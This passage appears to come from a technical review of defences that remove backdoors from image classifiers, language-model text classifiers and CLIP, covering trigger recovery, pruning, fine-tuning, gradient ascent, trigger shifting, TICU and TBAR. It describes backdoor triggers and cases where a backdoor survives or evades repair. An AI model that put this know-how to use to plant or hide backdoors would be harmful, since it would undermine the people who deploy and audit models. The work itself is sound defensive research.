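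The filter computes this average for each incoming image and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, fewer than 1.63% of triggered images got past the filter on any BadNets network. On the two Trojan networks, 4.3% and 28.5% got past. The filter doesn't change the model, so the model's clean accuracy stays the same, but rejecting one clean image in 20 is a serious drawback for a car that reads traffic signs. Wang and colleagues present the filter partly as a way to gain time while the defender repairs the model.

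Pruning sets neurons to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the recovered patch stops working. On the German signs, pruning about 30% of the layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.40% to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points from 96.51%. It took this many neurons because lower-ranked ones can also activate the backdoor. On digits and PubFig, pruning 10% to 30% brought the ASR to zero.

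On the YouTube faces, accuracy dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time the ASR had fallen to 1.6%. The layer has only 160 neurons, and those that respond to the trigger are mixed with those that distinguish faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the ASR below 1% on all four BadNets networks and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. A defender may therefore have to try several layers.

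Pruning failed on the Trojan network with the square trigger. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered patch worked on 10.1% of images, but the true trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who could test only the recovered patch would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

The two triggers activate largely different neurons. For the top 1% of neurons under each trigger, Wang and colleagues divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The ratio was 0.58 to 0.89 on the BadNets networks but 0.104 on this one. At that ratio, two sets of 41 neurons share about eight. A defender with the true trigger could rank the neurons by their response to it, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing this.

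### Fine-tuning with three kinds of data

For relabelled fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues took a clean 10% sample of the training data, stamped the recovered patch on a fifth of it and kept the correct labels. For the German traffic signs, the sample was about 3,500 images, 700 of them stamped. For PubFig, they used the whole training set, which has only 5,850 images. They then trained each network for one epoch.

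They repeated the procedure with the true trigger in place of the recovered patch, and again with no stamped images. Each cell gives the true trigger's attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images, both in per cent.

| Network | Before | Recovered patch | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90 / 98.54 | 0.57 / 97.69 | 0.29 / 97.77 | 93.37 / 97.38 |
| German signs | 97.40 / 96.51 | 0.14 / 92.91 | 0.19 / 90.06 | 95.69 / 92.02 |
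| YouTube faces | 97.20 / 97.50 | 6.70 / 97.90 | 0.00 / 97.90 | 95.10 / 97.80 |
| PubFig faces | 97.03 / 95.69 | 6.09 / 97.38 | 1.41 / 97.38 | 93.30 / 97.69 |
| Trojan, square | 99.90 / 70.80 | 3.70 / 79.20 | 0.00 / 79.60 | 10.91 / 79.50 |
| Trojan, watermark | 97.60 / 71.40 | 0.00 / 78.80 | 0.00 / 79.60 | 0.00 / 79.50 |

Retraining with the recovered patch worked nearly as well as retraining with the true trigger, and it succeeded on the Trojan network where pruning had failed. The true trigger's advantage was largest on faces. On PubFig, guessing among 65 people would give an ASR of 1.5%. The network retrained with the true trigger had about that ASR, but the one retrained with the recovered patch had four times that, so part of its backdoor probably survived.

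The true trigger did worse only on the German signs. The difference in ASR is about six of the 12,630 test images and means little. The difference in clean accuracy, 2.85 points, is about 360 images, which is too many for the choice of test images to explain. Wang and colleagues give no reason for it. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points on this dataset, so most of the damage seems to come from further training on a small sample. The rest may be variation between training runs, which readers can't check because the paper gives only one figure for each condition. There is no obvious reason why the true trigger itself would lower accuracy, since the square sat in a corner and hid nothing important.

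Retraining on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% on all four BadNets networks, so the stamped images, not the extra training, removed those backdoors. Clean images weakened the Trojan backdoors much more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the attack's reliance on a few specific neurons.

One epoch is a short test of clean fine-tuning, though. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classifiers, notes that fine-tuning alone is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues planted clean-label backdoors in German traffic sign classifiers, and these faded within a few epochs.

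### Why correct labels remove the association

The gradient of the loss shows why the stamped images matter so much. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, $w_{ki}$ the weight from that neuron to the score of class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{ki}} = (p_k - y_k)\, a_i,$$

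where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

On the German signs, neurons that the trigger excites have an average activation of 43 on clean images and 304 on stamped ones. For a stop sign, the gradient for the weight from such a neuron to the target class "speed limit" is the probability the network gives that class times the neuron's activation. If the probability is 1% for a clean stop sign, the gradient is $0.01 \times 43$, or 0.43. If it is 99% for a stamped one, the gradient is $0.99 \times 304$, or about 301. The stamped image therefore changes the weight about 700 times as much, in the direction that lowers the "speed limit" score. The clean image barely changes it, because the network already classifies the image correctly and the neuron has a fairly low activation.

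The square is also equally common in every class of the sample, so it no longer helps the network predict the label. The same is true of harmless reflections when they are added to every class.

The method needs correct labels, because training on poisoned images that still have the attacker's labels would reinforce the backdoor. It also needs some unstamped clean images to preserve accuracy, and access to the weights, so a customer who can only send queries to someone else's model can't use it. Wang and colleagues found that the amount of data and the share of stamped images made little difference. Fine-tuning takes more computation than pruning, but 10 to 100 times less than training from scratch.

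The training covers only the pattern on the stamped images. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting nine identical white squares in one network, each in a different position and all with the same target class. One round of recovery and fine-tuning disabled only one square. A defender who knew one square and stopped there would have left other planted triggers working, along with any effective patterns the attacker never planted. After three rounds, the ASR of all nine was below 5%. If each round recovered one square, at least six stopped working without appearing in the fine-tuning data, so unlearning one trigger can also weaken similar ones.

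### Applying the trigger to activations instead of pixels

The search for a small patch works poorly when the trigger is large. On the 32 × 32 pixel images of German signs, Wang and colleagues could not identify the target class when the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels. *Narcissus*, which uses a trigger that covers the whole image, reports that recovered versions of such triggers tend to be inaccurate.

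A trigger that is hard to recover as an image may still have a simple effect inside the network. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) estimates that effect. A neuron's trigger-activated change is its activation on a triggered image minus its activation on the clean original. A defender who has the trigger can measure this by running both images through the network.

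Without the trigger, Iwahana and colleagues estimate the change in the last hidden layer from clean images. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in that layer and $w_k$ the vector of weights for class $k$. They look for the smallest single shift $s$ that moves every clean image into class $t$:

$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_t - w_j)\cdot(\phi(x_i) + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne t$$

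Suppose there are two classes, $w_t - w_j$ has length 1, and the scores of three images fall short of class $t$ by 2, 3 and 5. The shortest shift that moves all three into class $t$ then has length 5. For each competing class, only the image that falls furthest short matters. With ten classes and 2,500 images, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine. The problem is also convex, so a solver can find the best answer, whereas a search over pixels may end at a poor one. The shift is unusually short for a backdoored class, which identifies it as the target.

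The repair is relabelled fine-tuning with the stamp applied to the activations:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(\text{softmax}(W^\top(\phi(x) + s) + b),\, y\big)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and biases, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the repair. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second trains the network to give the correct label despite the shift.

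Across six attacks, retraining reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.71% to 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.95% to 2.39% on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The ordinary patch was the hardest case on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 10.88% after retraining. The ASR of the input-aware attack, which computes a new pattern for each image, fell to 0.38% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the signs. Patterns that look different may therefore cause much the same shift in the last layer, where they all have to raise the score of one class.

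The CIFAR-10 result is only weak evidence for this particular method, however. Fine-pruning, an older defence that removes neurons inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network, cut the same attack's success rate to 0.32%. On the signs, fine-pruning left the rate at 75.58%, so the newer method's result there is more impressive. The newer method also uses no triggered images in its repair, so the earlier layers may still respond to the trigger even if the last layer no longer acts on it.

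### Compact and diffuse triggers

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) recover a patch much as Wang and colleagues do, but use its size to choose the repair. They keep the network's weights $W$ fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to $W$. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $W$ contains 262,144 numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains 8,192.

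If the recovered mask is compact, the defenders stamp the patch on 2,000 clean images and train the adapter with the correct labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, they take this as a sign that the real trigger covers the whole image and that the search has failed. They fine-tune briefly on clean images instead, because stamping the recovered pattern on images would train the network to ignore something the attacker doesn't use. They expect clean training to help because an image-wide trigger works largely through features that ordinary images also activate, so the training changes those features. It may not remove a patch trigger, which can work through neurons that clean images don't activate.

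Iwahana and colleagues' results with other defences partly support this. On German signs, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes on clean images, left the patch's ASR at 100% but reduced the warp's to 0.01%. A blended image also covers the whole picture, but its ASR was still 60.78%. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM brought all three ASRs below 5%. So whether clean images are enough depends on more than how much of the picture the trigger covers.

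Arazzi and Nocera tested patches, blends and warps on four datasets and four network architectures. When they identified the target class correctly, the ASR after repair had a mean of 19.9% and a median of 9.7%. Averaged over the datasets, it was about 25% for patches, 18% for blends and 20% for warps, so the method did no better on patches, even though it is suited to compact triggers. The architecture mattered more than the type of trigger. On CIFAR-10, repair reduced the warp's ASR from 87% to 7% with ResNet-18 but only from 98% to 92% with DenseNet.

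The paper attributes these per-network results to the patch-based repair. It adds that the method would pass the worst cases to clean fine-tuning, but does not report separate results for them. The case for treating diffuse triggers differently is therefore plausible but poorly tested.

Mask size may also be a bad guide. Arazzi and Nocera report in an appendix that the Narcissus trigger, which covers the whole image, produced compact masks of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024, although their main text calls the masks for this attack large and diffuse. Once they knew the target class, the patch-based repair cut the ASR from about 100% to between 0.2% and 8.7% on three convolutional networks, so a patch can apparently substitute for a trigger that looks nothing like it.

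Their figures are probably optimistic for a defender without the trigger. For each repair, they kept the training stage with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) among those where clean accuracy had fallen by no more than 5 points. Measuring ASR requires the attacker's trigger. A defender who used the recovered patch to choose could be misled, as with the pruned Trojan network. With the trigger, a defender can choose reliably and doesn't need the mask test, since they can blend or warp the clean images themselves.

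Because the original weights never change, removing the adapter would restore the backdoor. In one test, Arazzi and Nocera trained a network to hide an image-wide trigger from their detection method. During the repair, the network's attack success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one epoch to the next.

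## Text classifiers: when unlearning sends the trigger to another class

Relabelled fine-tuning gives the model the correct label for every triggered input. Gradient ascent, the other common unlearning method, penalises the attacker's label without specifying a replacement. The trigger can then produce a different wrong label, which the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count.

### Gradient ascent on a known token

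Suppose an attacker has trained a film-review classifier to label any review ending in the token "cf" as positive. The defender knows the token and has some poisoned reviews that contain it. As Chapagain and colleagues write the method, the defender minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x \oplus t), y^*)\big],$$

where $t$ is the trigger and $y^*$ the target class. The minus sign makes training raise the second term, while the first preserves accuracy on clean reviews. The defender doesn't need to know the correct labels of the poisoned reviews, which makes the method convenient when the attacker has falsified them.

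To see where the probability goes, let $z_k$ be the model's raw score for class $k$, called a logit. The model turns logits into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss on a triggered input is $-\log p_{y^*}$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \ne y^*.$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in the direction of its derivative. The target's derivative is negative, so its logit falls. The other derivatives are positive, so every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its class already has, whether or not that class is the correct one. These rises add up exactly to the target's fall.

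Suppose, for example, that a news classifier with three topics receives a story about world affairs that ends in the trigger "cf". The attacker's target is "Sports". The logits are 4 for "Sports", 1 for "Business" and 0 for "World", so the correct class is the least likely. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, after steps of gradient ascent applied directly to the logits. The step size is 10, which is large, to keep the example short.

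| Steps | Sports (target) | Business | World (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In the first step the target's logit falls by $10 \times (1 - 0.936)$, or about 0.64, while "Business" gains 0.47 and "World" gains 0.17. Because "Business" starts ahead of "World", it gains more at every step, and its lead grows from 1 to about 8. The story stops counting towards the ASR after the second step, but the model still misclassifies it and ends up assigning nearly all the probability to "Business".

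The outcome depends on which class starts in second place. If "World" had started at 1 and "Business" at 0, the same three steps would have produced the correct answer. Gradient ascent can therefore work well when the rest of the text still has some influence on the prediction.

### How the trigger acquires a new meaning

In training, the method changes weights that many inputs share. Every triggered story contains "cf", so the updates from all of these stories add up in the weights that link "cf" to each class. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, argue that the remaining classes compete for the trigger until one dominates and "cf" becomes a trigger for that class. They call this trigger shifting.

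With only two classes, any triggered input that leaves the attacker's target class moves to the correct one. Suppose the defender applies gradient ascent to negative reviews that end in "cf" and carry the attacker's "positive" label. This pushes the "negative" logit up with a strength of $p_{\text{neg}}$, the model's current probability for that class. Fine-tuning on the same reviews with corrected labels pushes it up with a strength of $1 - p_{\text{neg}}$. Both raise the same logit, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat ascent on one class as equivalent to descent on the other. But as $p_{\text{neg}}$ rises, the push from ascent grows and the push from fine-tuning shrinks. Once the model gives the correct label with 99% probability, ascent pushes with a strength of 0.99 and fine-tuning with a strength of 0.01.

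The loss on the triggered reviews can therefore grow without limit, so gradient ascent has no stopping point. Training can keep raising it by strengthening the link between "cf" and "negative" until the model classifies even a glowing review that ends in "cf" as negative. The clean reviews in the first term of $L$ don't directly prevent this because they don't contain "cf".

The usual test would show complete success, because the ASR is measured only on negative reviews and the model now classifies all of those correctly. If half of the test reviews are positive, accuracy on triggered inputs is 50%, the same as when "cf" made the model predict "positive". To detect the shift, Zhao and colleagues add the trigger to test inputs from every class, keep the correct labels and measure accuracy.

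Relabelled fine-tuning could cause the same error if the defender added the trigger only to negative reviews, because the model would then learn to associate "cf" with the negative label. The defenders of image classifiers in the previous section avoided this by stamping the trigger on a sample from every class.

Gradient ascent has other problems besides trigger shifting. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) find in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that it often fails at unlearning in general, which they attribute to statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to retain. The dependence is strong here because a triggered review and its clean original share every word except the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues did remove backdoors from the image model CLIP by gradient ascent on true triggered examples, but continuing the training damaged the model.

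### Robust Gradient Ascent

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), keeps the two terms of gradient ascent but adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. A third term keeps the weights close to a reference model. In the two-class example, RGA would stop pushing on the "negative" logit once the model gives the right answer.

*Don't Shift the Trigger* tests RGA on the language models BERT, DistilBERT and LLaMA-2, used as classifiers. The triggers are the token "mn", a fixed phrase such as "no cross, no crown", and HiddenKiller, which rewrites the text into an unusual sentence structure, so the words vary while the grammatical pattern stays the same. The paper reports that RGA removes backdoors while preserving the models' usefulness.

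Slowing the ascent limits the damage, but RGA still doesn't specify which class the model should predict. If the wrong class ranks second by the time the ascent fades, the penalty doesn't correct that.

Chapagain and colleagues compared several methods on the same tasks and provide some of the clearest figures on shifting. One method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the triggered outputs as bad answers for the model to avoid and is more stable than plain gradient ascent. They tested it on a LLaMA-2 model with the HiddenKiller backdoor, using the SST-2 film reviews, with "positive" as the target class. NPO did very well on the two usual measures, cutting the ASR from 93.09% to 5.96% with 96.66% accuracy on clean reviews.

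Accuracy on triggered reviews was only 66.89%. An ASR of 5.96% means that the model labelled about 94% of the triggered negative reviews correctly. The test set is almost evenly split between positive and negative reviews, so for the overall accuracy to be this low, the model must have labelled only about 40% of the triggered positive reviews correctly and called the rest negative.

Part of this loss comes from the rewriting, which makes some reviews hard to classify. Even a model retrained from scratch on clean data scored only 78.99% on the same triggered reviews. But the remaining gap of 12 points is large and in the direction that Zhao and colleagues predict. The gap had a standard deviation of about 14 points across the three training runs, so the shift was probably severe in some runs and mild in others.

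### Training on pairs with and without the trigger

Chapagain and colleagues' own method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), trains the model to replace the attacker's answer with whatever it predicts without the trigger. For each clean text $x$, the defender makes a copy $x^t$ with the trigger inserted and trains the model to treat the two alike.

The loss has four terms:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \big[D(p\,\|\,q) + D(q\,\|\,p)\big] + 0.1\,\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + 0.05\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

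The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. It prevents the model from meeting the other terms by giving every input the same answer. In the second, $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities without and with the trigger, and $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree. This term uses both directions of the divergence to treat the clean and triggered predictions symmetrically. The third compares the model's internal representations $h$ of the clean and triggered texts, and is zero when they point in the same direction. The fourth penalises changes to the weights $\theta$ from their values $\theta_0$ in the backdoored model.

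A small divergence limits how much the trigger can change the prediction. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, and no class's probability can change by more than this amount. Suppose the model calls the review "A cinematic disaster" negative with 90% probability, and inserting "cf" lowers this to 10%, giving a divergence of 1.76. If TICU raises the probability with "cf" to 85%, the divergence falls to 0.011, and the bound on the change is $\sqrt{0.0055}$, or 7.4 percentage points. The actual change is 5 points. A change of at most 7.4 points can't flip a 90% prediction to any other class.

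The bound applies only to pairs whose divergence the defender has made small. Chapagain and colleagues state that it does not formally guarantee unlearning, because training minimises the divergence over the available triggers and may not make it small for others. A model trained to unlearn "cf" could still respond to "mn" if the attacker had planted both. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether removing one backdoor helps remove another in models that generate text.

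### Results on five models

Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on three datasets: SST-2, AG News (news stories in four topics) and HSOL (social-media posts, classified for hate speech). They used BERT, DistilBERT and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2). They trained only low-rank adapters for the large models. The triggers were a rare token, a fixed phrase and HiddenKiller's sentence structure, giving 45 combinations of dataset, model and trigger. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training texts outside the target class, and the ASR before repair ranged from 72% to 100%.

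The baselines were plain gradient ascent, RGA and NPO. The paper reports only the strongest baseline in each setting, which was RGA in 38 cases and NPO in seven. Plain gradient ascent was never the strongest, which supports Zhao and colleagues' case against it but also means the paper doesn't report how badly it did.

The main measure is the absolute gap in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and a model retrained on clean data. The figures in the table are averages over the five models. Each cell gives the result for TICU first and the strongest baseline second.

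| Dataset | Trigger | Gap in triggered accuracy (points) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Token | 1.9 / 2.1 | 9.1 / 7.9 |
| SST-2 | Phrase | 1.7 / 3.2 | 10.4 / 8.1 |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 1.5 / 4.1 | 27.9 / 21.9 |
| AG News | Token | 1.4 / 1.8 | 10.5 / 11.7 |
| AG News | Phrase | 1.5 / 2.4 | 10.9 / 12.4 |
| AG News | Sentence structure | 8.5 / 8.2 | 32.4 / 29.7 |
| HSOL | Token | 0.8 / 1.4 | 7.3 / 8.5 |
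| HSOL | Phrase | 2.9 / 2.4 | 23.1 / 11.5 |
| HSOL | Sentence structure | 2.5 / 1.7 | 54.4 / 49.7 |

TICU had a smaller gap than the baseline in 30 of the 45 settings, but a lower ASR in only 17. In 18 of those 30, its advantage was smaller than the baseline's standard deviation over three runs. The clear improvements include the LLaMA-2 model on which NPO had shifted the trigger to another class, although the baseline's runs varied a lot there. They also include Qwen2 on film reviews, where TICU cut the gap for the phrase from 2.62 to 0.27 points.

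The ASR of 60.30% that the paper reports for TICU on HSOL, using DistilBERT and the phrase, is almost certainly a misprint, because the triggered accuracy reported for the same test is 95.29%. About half of the test posts lie outside the target class, so a model that got 60% of those wrong could have an accuracy of at most 70%. An ASR of 6.03% would be consistent with the reported accuracy and would lower the average in the table from 23.1% to 12.3%.

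HiddenKiller was the hardest attack. On AG News with Mistral, TICU left an ASR of 69.07% and a triggered accuracy of 46.80%, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model. RGA did about as badly. With Qwen2, RGA clearly beat TICU against this attack on both AG News and HSOL. HiddenKiller's trigger is a sentence structure, which is harder to insert than a token because the defender has to rewrite the whole text, which may change the meaning that the two copies are supposed to share.

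The repair did little harm to clean accuracy, which changed by at most 0.55 points in either direction on BERT and DistilBERT. LLaMA-2 lost between 1 and 2 points on film reviews, where the baselines preserved more accuracy.

The fourth term of the loss mattered most. Removing it raised the ASR for the token on AG News with Qwen2 from 9.33% to 40.93%. This is odd, because the term pulls the weights back towards the backdoored model. Chapagain and colleagues suggest that it stabilises training and prevents trigger shifting, but the ASR measures the original backdoor, so shifting can't explain the rise.

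Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU with an estimated trigger, not a known one. They first ran CUBE, which groups training texts by their internal representations and flags small, compact groups as poisoned. They then looked for tokens, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common among the flagged texts. They did not measure how accurate this detection was or repeat the test with the true poisoned samples. A bad estimate could therefore have caused the failure on Mistral, and a defender who knew the trigger might do better.

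### What to measure besides the attack success rate

To test for trigger shifting, the defender should add the trigger to inputs from every class, including the target class, and measure accuracy separately for each class. Overall accuracy is less informative. In the NPO example, it showed that something was wrong, but only the separate accuracies on positive and negative reviews showed which class the trigger now led the model to predict. With four classes, the defender should also record which wrong labels the model gives. If "Business" makes up a far larger share of the errors on triggered stories than on the same stories without the trigger, the trigger has probably shifted to that class.

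Triggered accuracy, like the ASR, needs to be compared with a clean model's. After TICU, BERT's triggered accuracy against HiddenKiller on HSOL was 74.65%, close to the retrained model's 74.77%. Its ASR was 47.55%, which could mean that part of the backdoor remained. But if the retrained model makes the same kind of errors, its ASR is also close to 50%, and the errors come from HiddenKiller's rewriting of the text. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's ASR, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

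The absolute gap that Chapagain and colleagues use also has a drawback, because it penalises a model for beating the retrained one. On HSOL with the token, DistilBERT scored 95.53% on triggered posts after TICU and 94.57% after RGA, but RGA ranks higher because its score is closer to the retrained model's 94.54%. Across the 45 settings, TICU had the higher triggered accuracy in 35 and the smaller gap in 30.

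A defender who can insert the trigger can also count how often inserting it changes the predicted label. This requires no retrained model or correct labels, and it detects a shift to any class. If the trigger rewrites the sentence, some label changes are harmless, but a single meaningless token should cause almost none. The defender should report clean accuracy with this count, because a model that gives every text the same label would also have a count of zero. Even a count of zero would apply only to the trigger tested, not to the other patterns that Abad and colleagues found.

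## CLIP: subtracting a known trigger from the weights

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. They are trained on captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of short descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and chooses the closest, so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize.

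Retraining such a model from scratch is too expensive for most defenders, and an attacker needs very little poisoned data to put a backdoor in one. *CleanCLIP* (2023) cites an attack that poisoned 0.01% of the training data.

Gradient ascent trains a model away from the attacker's label, whereas TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), a method by Abdelraheem and colleagues, first strengthens the backdoor with further training. It then measures how the weights changed and subtracts a multiple of that change.

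### How TBAR works

The defender collects a small set of triggered images that carry the attacker's label and trains the backdoored model on them a little longer. If $\theta_b$ stands for the weights before this training and $\theta_{b+t}$ for the weights after it, the difference is an estimate of the trigger's direction:

$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

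The second formula gives the repaired weights. To choose $\alpha$, the defender tries a range of values and tests each repaired model on validation images, with and without the trigger.

A toy model with two weights shows why the choice matters. It classifies an image as a banana if the score $s = w_1 c + w_2 t$ is above zero, and as a dog otherwise. The content $c$ is 1 for a banana and −1 for a dog, and $t$ is 3 if the image has the trigger and 0 if not. Suppose the attacker's training has left both weights at 2. A dog then scores −2 without the trigger and $-2 + 6 = 4$ with it, so the model misclassifies dogs as bananas when the trigger is present.

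Further training on triggered dogs labelled "banana" changes each weight in proportion to its input, which is −1 for the content and 3 for the trigger. If the change is $(-0.2,\ 0.6)$, subtracting it $\alpha$ times gives these scores:

| $\alpha$ | Weights | Dog | Dog with trigger | Banana | Banana with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.2, 1.4 | −2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
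| 3 | 2.6, 0.2 | −2.6 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.2, −1.6 | −3.2 | −8.0 | 3.2 | −1.6 |

With $\alpha = 1$ the backdoor still works, and with $\alpha = 3$ the trigger has little effect. With $\alpha = 6$ the trigger has the opposite effect, and the model classifies a banana with the trigger as a dog. Clean accuracy is perfect and the ASR is zero at $\alpha = 6$, so neither measure reveals the problem. This is the trigger shifting that Zhao and colleagues found in text classifiers. Abdelraheem and colleagues report only these two measures, so it is unknown whether their repaired models classify triggered images correctly.

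If TBAR's extra training is one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$, then TBAR is equivalent to one step of gradient ascent, because $\hat\tau_t = -\eta\nabla L$ and subtracting $\alpha\hat\tau_t$ from $\theta_b$ gives $\theta_b + \alpha\eta\nabla L$. The methods differ over longer training. Gradient ascent computes each new gradient from a model it has already pushed away from the attacker's label, and nothing limits how far the loss can rise. TBAR computes its gradients while the loss on triggered images is falling towards zero, then moves the model along a single straight line.

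### Does the backdoor have a direction of its own?

Subtraction removes the backdoor cleanly only if the change in weights affects only triggered images. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this property weight disentanglement. The paper studies task vectors, which are the changes in a model's weights when it learns a task. Its definition requires that adding a task's vector changes the model's output only on that task's inputs.

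Abdelraheem and colleagues treat clean images and triggered images as two tasks. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be CLIP's weights before the attack, and $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$ the vectors for the clean and triggered tasks. Their hypothesis is that

$$f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean} \\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger} \end{cases}$$

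The disentanglement error measures how often the model with both vectors disagrees with the model that has only the relevant one. If the two models disagree on 3% of clean images and 2% of triggered ones, the error is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

For the test, they scaled $\hat\tau_t$ until subtracting it brought the ASR to zero, and used the scaled vector as the trigger vector. The clean vector was the rest of the change from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to $\theta_b$. They then varied the strength of both vectors and found a large region of low error for all three attacks they tried.

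Part of this result follows from the construction. At full strength, adding both vectors to CLIP gives the backdoored model, and adding only the clean vector gives the repaired model. The error on clean images therefore measures how often the repair changes a prediction, which is close to what clean accuracy already measures. The error on triggered images is more informative. It is low only if adding the trigger vector to the original CLIP makes it respond to the trigger as the backdoored model does, so a low error is good evidence that the vector contains the backdoor.

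In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments, the error was small only near the pre-trained weights, and networks with random weights did not have the property at all. Subtracting an ordinary task's vector from the CLIP model ViT-B/32 lowered average accuracy on that task only from 48.4% to 24.0%, with a limit on how much other abilities could be damaged. Backdoors may be easier to remove because they depend on one simple feature. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that weight disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining its cause.

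### Results with the true trigger

In the first set of experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained only the image half of ViT-B/32 on three labelled image datasets: SUN397 (scenes), CIFAR100 (small images in 100 classes) and a 45,000-image sample of ImageNet. They poisoned 3% of the training images and used 2,000 triggered examples for the repair. The patch was a 16 × 16 square of random noise at a random position, and the blend mixed noise into the whole image at a ratio of 0.2. The figures are percentages, averaged over four runs.

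| Dataset | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy before any fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | Patch | 91.40 → 1.25 | 74.43 → 70.68 | 61.46 |
| SUN397 | Blend | 99.92 → 0.00 | 74.72 → 73.36 | 61.46 |
| SUN397 | Warp | 99.62 → 0.00 | 74.71 → 73.31 | 61.46 |
| CIFAR100 | Patch | 99.96 → 0.02 | 88.77 → 85.61 | 62.46 |
| CIFAR100 | Blend | 99.98 → 0.18 | 88.71 → 85.17 | 62.46 |
| CIFAR100 | Warp | 99.72 → 0.04 | 88.66 → 87.61 | 62.46 |
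| ImageNet | Patch | 93.56 → 1.96 | 67.23 → 63.85 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet | Blend | 99.91 → 0.00 | 67.50 → 66.06 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet | Warp | 99.86 → 0.00 | 67.64 → 65.77 | 59.58 |

The ASR fell below 2% in every case, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. The loss looks larger as a share of the accuracy gained in training, which the last column shows. CLIP already recognised 59.58% of the ImageNet pictures before fine-tuning, and training on the poisoned data raised this by 7.65 points. Removing the patch lowered accuracy by 3.38 points, or 44% of that gain. On CIFAR100, where training gained much more, the same repair removed 12% of the gain.

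The warp was an easier test than the original WaNet attack. Abdelraheem and colleagues left out the noise mode, which teaches a network to distinguish the attacker's warp from similar ones. They also used a separate control point for every pixel instead of a 4 × 4 grid.

TBAR also works on other pre-trained models, though the loss of accuracy varies. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, removing the patch from the SUN397 model left an ASR of 5.11% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.99% to 67.48%. On a transformer pre-trained on images without captions, the ASR fell to 0.11% or less for all three triggers, and accuracy dropped by about 5 points for the blend and the warp.

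### Reusing a trigger vector on another model

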